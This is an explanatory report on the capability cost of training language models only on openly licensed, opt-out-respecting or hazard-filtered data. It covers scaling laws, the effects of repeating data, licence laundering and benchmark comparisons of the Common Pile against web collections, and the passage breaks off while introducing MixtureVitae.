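# How much capability AI models lose when trained only on licensed or filtered data

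## What is restricted and how the cost is measured

AI developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, most of it copied from the public web. Some of that text is under copyright, some comes from sites whose owners have asked AI companies to stay away, and some teaches things that developers would rather their models did not know. Developers can leave such material out, but the resulting model may be less capable. The size of this loss, called the capability cost, affects which restrictions companies adopt. They can easily accept a restriction that leaves capability unchanged, but are unlikely to implement one that puts them far behind their rivals. Estimates of the loss range from about zero to very large, partly because the restrictions differ and partly because researchers measure the loss in different units.

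### How a model learns from web text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token slightly more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The public Internet became the default source of text because nothing else was big enough, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages dating back to 2008, and remove the junk.

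A model learns subjects such as chemistry as a by-product of predicting text, because knowing some chemistry makes the next line of a chemistry textbook easier to predict. A later stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that this stage mainly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Removing a subject from the data therefore tends to remove it from the model, but a few overlooked passages can be enough for the model to learn some of it. The paper gives the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which was trained on English documents but learned basic French because some of them quoted occasional French phrases.

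### The restrictions, from narrow to severe

The narrowest restriction removes a single hazardous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. They had another language model list technical terms, then dropped every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the hazard filter's precision at 44% when it catches 98% of its target, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place.

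Developers remove toxic content in a similar way. A small classifier scores each document for insults, threats and the like, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. The share of documents removed depends on the threshold, so there is no standard figure.

Honouring opt-outs lets website owners decide whether their pages are used for AI training. Owners who object usually say so in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started from FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from Common Crawl, and removed every document whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt only when it copies a page, so a page copied in 2015 stays in the archive even if the owner blocked crawlers in 2023. Fan and colleagues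 applied the newer rules to the old copies. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss multilingual model of the same name, did the same and found that English text shrank more than text in other languages.

Counting restricted websites gives different results from counting restricted tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5% of the sites examined block Common Crawl's crawler. Large sources block crawlers far more often than small ones. A 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, cited in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains in three training collections, but on only 3.4% of a random sample.

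The severe option is to use only text that the developer has paid for or that carries an open licence. This excludes most of the web, because hardly any page owners have given permission, whereas opt-outs exclude only pages whose owners object. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those in existence, for pages with a Creative Commons notice. A notice often covers only a photograph and not the text around it, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept 537. After cleaning, they had 58 gigabytes, or about 14.5 billion tokens at their own conversion rate, compared with trillions in an ordinary web collection. Papers, patents, computer code, government records and old books brought the cleaned total to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. This is a sizeable collection, but unlike an ordinary web collection, it has few personal blogs,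 hobby pages or sports articles.

Buying licences could fill some of the gaps, as far as the budget allows. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a pretraining collection, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

The share of data removed poorly predicts how much capability a model loses. The weapons-biology filter and the opt-out filter each remove about 8%, but the weapons-biology filter targets everything on its subject, while the opt-out filter leaves many duplicates behind. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with *New York Times* pages. These made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% after the opt-out filter, largely because other sites had republished the articles.

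### What a licence covers, and what a label hides

Under Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition*, material is openly licensed if "anyone can freely access, use, modify, and share" it "for any purpose", with at most a requirement to credit the source and keep the material open. Creative Commons licences that require only attribution (CC BY), or attribution and the same terms on any adaptation (CC BY-SA), qualify, as does the MIT licence, which is common in software. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations do not. Kandpal and colleagues also accept the public domain, which includes works whose copyright has expired and most writing by US federal employees. They concede that someone who chose an open licence years ago may not have had AI training in mind.

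A dataset's licence is separate from the licences of the documents inside it. Several of the best-known web collections, including FineWeb, carry an open licence called ODC-By. This licence applies to the collection as a compilation, while the bloggers and newspapers in it keep the copyright in their own text. So a developer can train on an "openly licensed dataset" in which almost none of the text is openly licensed.

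Licence labels can also be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues use "licence laundering" to describe someone passing on a work they do not own under a licence the owner never gave. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026) extends the term to any loss or replacement of rights as material moves from dataset to model to application. Its main example is Books3, a set of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under an MIT label. Developers trained models on it and released them under their own terms, which gave no sign that the books were pirated. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge accepted the training itself as fair use but did not excuse the company for obtaining and storing pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

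Books3 is an extreme case, but missing licences are common. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% pass through at least one item with no declared licence. Their sample covers only models that disclose their training data, about 7% of those on the sharing site Hugging Face, so the rate for the rest is unknown. Even a permissive label applied in good faith may be defective. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt and Adams, 2026) describes items whose publishers promise free use but omit the licence text and notices that make the promise effective.

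If copyrighted text slips into a supposedly open collection, the model trained on it will look better than it should, and the capability lost by training only on openly licensed data will look smaller than it is. Kandpal and colleagues therefore dropped several popular sources, along with text generated by models trained on unlicensed material.

### Points, nats and compute

The simplest measure of lost capability is the difference in benchmark scores. Researchers train two models with the same amount of computation and compare the percentage of test questions each gets right. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and ARC consists of school science questions. Both rely on textbook knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible of four endings to an everyday scene, and in PIQA it chooses which of two methods would work for a practical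 task. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend most on blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. A restriction that keeps science papers but removes blogs can therefore move MMLU and HellaSwag scores in opposite directions, which an average of the two would hide.

Differences in benchmark points are also less informative for weak models. The 1.5-billion-parameter models that Fan and colleagues trained score 32% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, so there is little room for a gap between them. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice tests to measure any ability, even when trained on unfiltered data, so they measured loss instead.

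Loss directly measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. A loss of 2.00 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Loss works for models of any size, but few people know intuitively how large a nat is, and the difficulty of reducing loss by one nat depends on the starting point. Shilov and colleagues note that going from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2.

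Their remedy is to convert loss into effective compute: the training compute that an unrestricted model would need to do as well as the restricted one. They trained four unrestricted models of increasing size and fitted a curve,

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ the compute, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the fit supplies. To price a restriction, one finds the point where the curve reaches the restricted model's loss and reads off the compute.

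An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. A laboratory spends the same compute on two models. The unrestricted one scores 60% on a benchmark and has a loss of 2.00 nats; the restricted one scores 59%, with a loss of 2.06. One point hardly seems worth discussing. Now suppose that $\beta$ is 0.05. The effective compute of the restricted model, as a fraction of what the laboratory spent, is

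$$\left(\frac{2.00}{2.06}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 0.55$$

An unrestricted model could have reached the same loss with 55% of the compute. If the run cost $100 million, $45 million of that went to making up for the restriction. The gap in loss and the wasted compute are both correct descriptions, but the compute figure is less robust because it depends on the fitted curve. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same gap in loss would correspond to about 26% wasted compute instead of 45%.

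Researchers report losses in effective compute as either percentages or multiples, which can make very different losses look similar. Shilov and colleagues use percentages, where a 95% penalty means that a twentieth of the compute would have been enough to reach the same result. Rathi and Radford use multiples, and the largest slowdown they report is 7,000-fold. That is a penalty of about 99.99%, which looks close to 95% but is 350 times more severe.

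When a filter targets one subject, researchers report two scores because a single score would mislead. One covers the forget domain, the subject they want to remove, and the other covers the retain domain, everything they want to keep. Shilov and colleagues removed the biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a small model on the rest. Measured in effective compute, the model lost 95% on biology and 7% on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, but gained 10% on culture, geography and history. It gained because they kept the number of training steps fixed, so other articles replaced the missing biology. Comparisons at "equal compute" generally involve this kind of substitution. It does little harm when a filter removes 8% of a huge collection, but much more when nearly all the web text is gone and the developer has to train the model on the same documents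 repeatedly.

### Which losses count as a cost

The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to medicine, which Rathi and Radford set out to remove as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it is the result they wanted. The same models showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions in biology, the other sciences or the humanities. When a filter targets hazardous knowledge, losing ability in the removed subject is usually the purpose, and losing general ability is an unwanted side effect. Opt-outs and licence rules have no such target subject, or "forget domain". Developers who honour a medical publisher's robots.txt are not trying to make a model ignorant of medicine, so any medical ability it loses is also an unwanted side effect.

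Complying also takes money and labour, which no benchmark measures. Hazard filtering is cheap. A two-stage version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, in which a classifier reviews the documents that a word list flags, used less than 1% as much compute as training and ran for a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia chips. Open licensing takes more human work. EleutherAI's *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* lists obstacles such as unreliable metadata, the expense of digitising physical records, and the need for legal and technical skills in the same team. A developer has to weigh that expense against the risk of a settlement like Anthropic's.

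AI safety researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe or otherwise acceptable. They worry that if the acceptable version of a product is worse or more expensive, a company under competitive pressure has a reason to build the other one. Lost general ability and compliance work both count toward the tax, but lost hazardous knowledge counts only to the extent that legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, needed it. Respecting copyright presents a developer with the same kind of trade-off, although it is not alignment in the narrow sense.

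### What each kind of evidence can show

Matched comparisons, which train the same model with the same compute and change only the data, are the best evidence of cause. They are also expensive, so the models are small, with a quarter of a billion parameters in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment and 6.9 billion in O'Brien and colleagues'. Finished models show what a team can achieve under a restriction when it tries hard, at a more realistic scale. But they differ from their rivals in many ways besides the data, and a good training recipe can hide a real loss of capability. Developers' behavior shows which losses they have been willing to accept, but it also reflects their legal exposure and public relations. For the largest models, a matched comparison would mean paying for an enormous training run twice, so the main alternative is to use scaling laws, which extrapolate from small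 runs and are only as reliable as the assumption that the trend continues.

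## What scaling laws predict when training data is removed

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to predict the loss of a larger one. Most scaling laws describe only the amount of text, but restricting training to licensed or filtered data also changes what kind of text is left.

### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

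$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. $E$ is a floor that exists because no model, however good, can know for certain which word comes next. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a model too small to capture every pattern in the text. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on too little text, and it is the only part that changes when a developer removes data and keeps the model the same size.

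Suppose a developer plans to train on 15 trillion tokens but loses 8% of them, the share that Fan and colleagues' opt-out filter removed. With the published constants, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the data term is 0.0840 nats at 15 trillion tokens and 0.0860 at 13.8 trillion. The loss rises by 0.002 nats, which lowers the probability the model typically gives to the right token by about 0.2%. With only 1 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.1793, so the loss is 0.095 nats higher than at 15 trillion and the typical probability is about 9% lower.

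These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded $\beta$ too far, and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, which the original team confirmed.

| Constants | $B$ | $\beta$ | Rise in loss, 15 to 13.8 trillion tokens | Rise in loss, 15 to 1 trillion tokens |
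|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.0020 | 0.095 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.0017 | 0.084 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.0010 | 0.053 |

The refit roughly halves both estimates, but the estimated effect of the larger cut is still about 50 times that of the smaller one. The dispute did not change the paper's main advice to increase model size and training tokens in proportion. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed this advice but found that the margin of error on one key exponent should have been more than 40 times wider. Extrapolation is a bigger concern for the worked example, because its 15 trillion tokens are 30 times as many as in the longest training run used for the original fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026)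 found that the formula's predictions get worse as compute is extrapolated further, so the figures in the table are best read as orders of magnitude.

### When the volume of text matters

Developers often have more tokens than they need, unlike the developer in the example, who is assumed to need all 15 trillion. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, so the compute budget and the model size together determine how many tokens a run uses. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that this number is smaller than the number of tokens in the collection, which makes training compute-limited. A developer who has 100 trillion usable tokens, but only enough compute to train on 15 trillion, can drop 8% of the collection and still train on 15 trillion different tokens, so the restriction doesn't reduce $D$.

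Training is data-limited when the developer has enough compute to train on more text than is available. Removing text then means a shorter training run or more repetition. Whether a collection is large enough depends on the model's size and the number of training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, so the roughly 460 billion openly licensed tokens that Kandpal and colleagues collected would be enough for a model with 23 billion parameters. But developers often train small models for much longer, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the same collection would be enough for only 230 million parameters.

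Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. A restriction that leaves enough text for today's models could therefore limit the capability of later models trained with more compute, even if it removes no more text.

Even in a compute-limited run, a restriction can do damage that the formula doesn't predict, because $D$ measures only the number of tokens, whether they come from spam or a medical textbook. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine came from removing particular tokens, and nobody could have predicted it from the number removed. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) separated the effect of the amount of text removed from the effect of its content by testing whether a model could recall facts in Persian after different parts of the Persian text were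 removed from its training data. Removing a similar amount of text at random left accuracy almost unchanged, as long as the passages that supported the facts stayed in.

### Repeating what is left

A developer who runs short of text can train on it more than once, as Kandpal and colleagues did with their Comma models. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) is the standard study of how well this works. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Repeating data up to about four times also hardly changed scores on 19 language tasks. Further passes helped less and less, and after about 16 they added very little.

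The team expressed this as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much as the repeated text:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15.4. By this formula, 1 trillion tokens read 15 times are equivalent to about 10.2 trillion fresh ones. For 10.2 trillion tokens, the loss formula, with the constants as printed, gives a loss 0.010 nats above that of the full 15 trillion, compared with 0.095 nats above it without repetition. Repetition would therefore remove about nine tenths of the increase in loss caused by the restriction.

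That is probably too optimistic for large models. The formula implies that extra passes never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out of the fit runs in which they had. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, went back to the original loss formula and added a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text at the expense of predicting new text. In its simplest version the penalty is

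$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $P$ is a fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so a large model on a small collection suffers most. Past a certain point, another pass raises the loss.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the harm from repetition tracks this combination, $R \cdot N/U$, almost exactly. When they gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of passes over web pages stayed near four. The usual advice to stop at about four passes therefore depends on the amount of text per parameter. In the worked example, with 1 trillion tokens read 15 times, $R \cdot N/U$ is 0.11 for a model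 with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. On Chai and Xiong's curve, repetition would harm the larger model about ten times as much, though both models are much larger than any they tested.

Whether repeating data helps also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong found that 12 passes over web pages were better than one, but 12 passes over computer code were worse. This is a drawback for openly licensed collections, which rely partly on code for their volume. Code can still serve as filler, since Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code without lowering its scores on language tasks.

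Better training methods can reduce the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% by using ten times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. Kim and colleagues also tuned weight decay and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models (ensembling). They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best result, even with unlimited compute. In Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, the loss under an earlier recipe fell to 3.35 nats and then rose as compute increased. With better settings and ensembling, it kept falling, to below 3.20 at ten times the compute.

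These gains are large, but the ensembling figures come from collections of only 100 million and 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues predict by extrapolation that the improvement will persist with more text. The methods also need a lot of extra compute, and they help any developer who runs out of text, including one with no restrictions on its training data.

A developer who buys licences faces a slightly different problem, because they also choose how much text to buy. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) works out the cheapest plan for a given price of text relative to compute. As text gets more expensive, the plan shifts towards smaller collections, more passes over the same text and smaller models. High licence fees would therefore limit the size of the model as well as the amount of text it is trained on.

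### When low-quality text becomes useful

Nearly all developers already remove most of the web from their training data because they consider it low quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token pool of Common Crawl pages and made five filtered versions of the sample.

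| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier judges to be in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and some similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

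Across the study, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for many different durations, often with many passes over the data, and adjusted the weight decay. They then compared the lowest loss that could be reached on each dataset with any amount of compute. They averaged the loss over three test collections of ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic text.

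Filtering clearly helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. After 100 billion tokens of training, the unfiltered sample was still behind four of the five filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample overtook all five, and it did so earlier in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37 nats, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Results on three easy question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

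Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only about 14 million, which could have made the first comparison unfair. The unfiltered sample still performed better.

They then deliberately made the data worse. In one test they added documents made of random strings from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words. In another they added real web pages with the words shuffled, up to eight times the volume of the original sample. Both hurt the smallest model. Larger models were almost unaffected by the random strings and benefited from the shuffled pages. At 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the largest beat the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. The researchers suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" near each other, and a model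 with enough capacity can learn that association. They expect confident falsehoods to do harm, but when they had a language model check web pages related to four academic subjects, pages that supported the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

To extend this result to all of Common Crawl, they repeated the RefinedWeb comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text won after about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it never won on the largest sample. Extrapolating in two different ways, they predict that unfiltered Common Crawl will beat RefinedWeb from about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, so the study gives no reason to stop filtering at present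 budgets. They do cite a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ FLOPs by 2030. Their own prediction extends a trend from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, so it could easily be off by a large factor.

### From quality filters to legal and safety filters

Some of Mohri and colleagues' findings are relevant to opt-outs, licences and hazard filters, though they did not test these. Legal restrictions remove text regardless of its quality, including newspapers and books that any quality filter would keep. If a large model can learn from shuffled web pages, it can presumably learn more from intact articles. So once training is data-limited, legal restrictions should reduce capability.

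The study does not show how much capability models lose when restricted sources are removed. Its filters removed between half and 98% of the text, while the opt-out filter removed 8%. It also did not test removing restricted sources from a collection that is already clean. Developers working far below $10^{30}$ FLOPs need that comparison because they will continue to filter for quality.

Average loss over general text is even less informative about the side effects of hazard filters, because it barely changes when a model loses one narrow subject. But the results with shuffled pages suggest a problem for such filters. If larger models learn more from fragments of information, a large model may learn things from the hazardous passages a filter misses that a small model would not. A filter that works in a small experiment might then be less effective at full scale. This is an inference from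 the junk-data tests, which involved no hazardous material.

### Why facts survive the loss of a source

Much of the information on the web appears in more than one source, which limits what a model loses when any single source is removed. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) compared a model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles with a model retrained without one of them. The retrained model kept facts that also appeared in other articles. It lost many of the facts found only in the missing article, but still got some of them right, apparently by inferring them from related articles.

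*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) deleted every document relevant to a set of trivia questions from a web collection and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had only ever had a few, since the model had mostly got those wrong anyway. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models recall common facts better, but that frequency alone does not determine whether a model learns a fact.

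A model should therefore lose little general knowledge when one newspaper is removed, especially if copies of its articles stay in the collection, as they did after Fan and colleagues' opt-out filter. This protection weakens when many similar sources are removed together. If every outlet that covers a local court blocks crawlers, there may be no other account of its cases. Redundancy also makes hazardous knowledge harder to filter out, because a filter has to catch nearly all the copies to have much effect.

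Redundancy also means that a collection holds less useful text than its token count suggests, particularly for a capable model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how individual documents would change a model's parameters during training. A text and its translation pushed the parameters in different directions in weak models but in similar directions in stronger ones, for which the translation was closer to a plain repeat. The team also trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents. The smaller models did about as well as they would have with unlimited text, but the penalty grew quickly with size. A small trial run on a restricted collection can therefore underestimate how much the restriction will hurt the full-sized model.

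### What synthetic text could add

Developers can also use a language model to write new training text or rephrase existing text, which could in principle replace some of the lost volume without repeating documents word for word. Even very simple variation can help. Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens on each pass, which removed about three quarters of the damage caused by increasing the number of passes from 4 to 16. With four passes or fewer, it made the results slightly worse.

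Rephrasing a text does not add facts to it, and a capable model may treat the new version as another copy. Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with nearly the same meaning start to accumulate in a synthetic collection when it is about a tenth of the size at which this happens in ordinary web text. Rewriting should therefore be better at replacing lost volume than lost subjects.

If the model that generates synthetic text learned from unlicensed books, its output can pass on some of their content, including new facts, to a model that never saw them. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text from such models for this reason. To follow the restriction fully, a developer has to generate text with a model trained under the same restriction. This may still help. Kim and colleagues trained a new model using an existing model of the same size as its teacher, and the new model reached a lower loss without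 any additional human-written text.

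## Controlled comparisons of openly licensed and unlicensed text

Researchers train identical models on different collections of text to measure how much the kind of text matters, a factor that scaling laws mostly leave out. The main comparison of openly licensed text with ordinary web text uses the Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues compiled in late 2024.

### What went into the Common Pile

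Kandpal and colleagues gathered 7.6 terabytes of text (which they round up to eight) from 30 sources. Nearly two thirds of it is computer code, and another 13% is patents. The rest includes research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, wikis, question-and-answer forums, textbooks, books published before 1929 and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. They then cut the collection to 1.8 terabytes, mostly by keeping only well-documented, educational code files in common programming languages. They also removed duplicates, badly scanned pages and toxic text.

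They left out sources whose licence information they did not trust, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, an existing set of video transcripts. To replace the transcripts, they hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original speech under an open licence. The licence rule removes a lot of text even in science, where open licences are common. The preprint server arXiv holds more than 2.4 million papers, but the team could use the full text of only about 321,000. They also included the abstracts of every arXiv paper, because arXiv's terms put abstracts in the public domain.

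The largest sources were not the most useful. To find out which were, the team trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and compared the scores. They then adjusted how often each source appears in training:

| Source | Share of the cleaned text | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 36% | 4% |
| Computer code | 14% | 13% |
| Research papers from the peS2o collection | 10% | 27% |
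| Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums | 5% | 13% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3% | 9% |
| Wikipedia and its sister projects | 3% | 9% |

They call the cleaned and reweighted version the Comma dataset, and later used it for two larger models of the same name.

### The matched comparison

Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of seven collections, Comma and six others, using the same architecture and settings. Three of the six others also aim to contain only openly licensed text. The Open License Corpus has 0.85 terabytes from 12 sources. Common Corpus is almost as big as the Common Pile but covers many languages, so it has much less English. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, because its makers reject even CC BY-SA, the licence that Wikipedia uses.

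The other three collections do not select for licences. FineWeb is a carefully filtered web collection, OSCAR is a web collection with little filtering, and the Pile is an older mixture of 22 sources. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, and the tests run from Comma's strongest against FineWeb, on the left, to its weakest:

| Collection | MMLU | ARC | SIQA | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | HellaSwag | Average |
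|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Openly licensed* | | | | | | | | |
| Comma | 29.5 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 32.4 | 29.6 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 34.2 | 37.7 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 61.0 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.1 | 38.5 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 59.4 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| KL3M | 26.3 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 58.2 | 29.9 | 34.2 |
| *Unlicensed* | | | | | | | | |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.0 | 40.3 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 | 42.4 |
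| OSCAR | 27.6 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 69.7 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 37.0 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 66.8 | 35.8 | 38.0 |

OpenBookQA tests elementary science, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SIQA tests understanding of social situations. The averages here cover the seven tests shown. The paper's averages are 1.3 to 2 points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test, but the ranking is the same.

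The Comma model's average score is 3.2 points below the FineWeb model's, a sizable gap given how weak all these models are. Guessing alone would score about 29% on average, and the Comma model's improvement over guessing is about three quarters of the FineWeb model's.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which unlicensed dataset Comma is compared with. Comma is level with OSCAR and more than a point ahead of the Pile. FineWeb is the fairest comparison, since a developer who ignores licences would use the best text available. But part of FineWeb's lead comes from careful selection, which is harder with little text to choose from. Kandpal and colleagues set the quality threshold for their openly licensed web pages extremely low, to remove only noise.

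The choice of openly licensed collection matters even more. Comma beats KL3M by 5 points, more than FineWeb's lead over Comma. A developer could therefore lose more capability by assembling open text badly, or by reading licences very strictly, than by giving up unlicensed text.

The models were trained on 28 billion tokens, equal to about 6% of the cleaned Common Pile, so little of it needed to be repeated. The gap therefore reflects the kind of text in each collection rather than a shortage of text. In a long training run, any loss from heavy repetition would add to this gap.

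### What open licences cover

HellaSwag (8.3 points), PIQA (7.6) and CommonsenseQA (4.0) account for about nine tenths of FineWeb's lead in the average. Comma and FineWeb are tied on ARC. Comma is 0.4 points ahead on MMLU, but that difference doesn't mean much because both models are only a few points above guessing.

The pattern makes sense because open licences are most common among people who don't make a living by selling their writing, such as civil servants, academics, programmers and Wikipedia volunteers. Funders require many academics to use them. These groups write a lot about science, law and software, which helps with MMLU and ARC.

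People who write about cooking, repairs or sport on their own websites rarely attach a licence, and without one the text is under copyright by default. The Common Pile's dedicated recipe source, Foodista, contributes less than a tenth of a gigabyte. Its news sources contain about 172,000 articles, mostly from non-profit and specialist outlets such as Global Voices and SciDev.Net. The older books describe daily life, but as it was a century ago. These gaps may help explain why a model trained on this mixture has trouble with PIQA's practical tasks.

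Another experiment suggests that small additions to the training data could help. Questions and exercises made for training models on particular tasks make up only 0.5% of the Comma dataset's mixture. A model trained without them scored 2.3 points lower on HellaSwag and 2.0 points lower on PIQA, but less than a point lower on ARC and MMLU. It scored 1.2 points higher on CommonsenseQA, and since each result comes from a single training run, some of these differences may be noise. The exercises may also have raised scores by getting the model used to the format of the tests, without teaching it much about everyday life.

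The shortage may ease with time. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, as more authors and institutions have adopted open licences. New material will help less if it is mostly more papers and code.

In an earlier study, *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) created the Open License Corpus and trained a model on it. They put copyrighted text in a separate store, which the model searches when it predicts the next token. If an owner objects, the developer can delete the text from the store without retraining the model. On subjects that the corpus covers poorly, the store closed about 90% of the gap with a model trained on the Pile. The developer still has to copy and use the unlicensed text, however, so this method doesn't meet a strict open-licence rule.

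### MixtureVitae

*MixtureVitae*, by Nguyen, May and colleagues, makes the strongest claim that openly licensed text can compete with web text. Their collection has 422 billion tokens, of which only 34.5 billion are raw web text. The largest part, 177 billion tokens, is instruction and reasoning data (questions with answers, worked solutions to maths problems, and programming exercises), much of it written by language models. Developers usually save such data for post-training, but Nguyen and colleagues included it in pretraining from the start.

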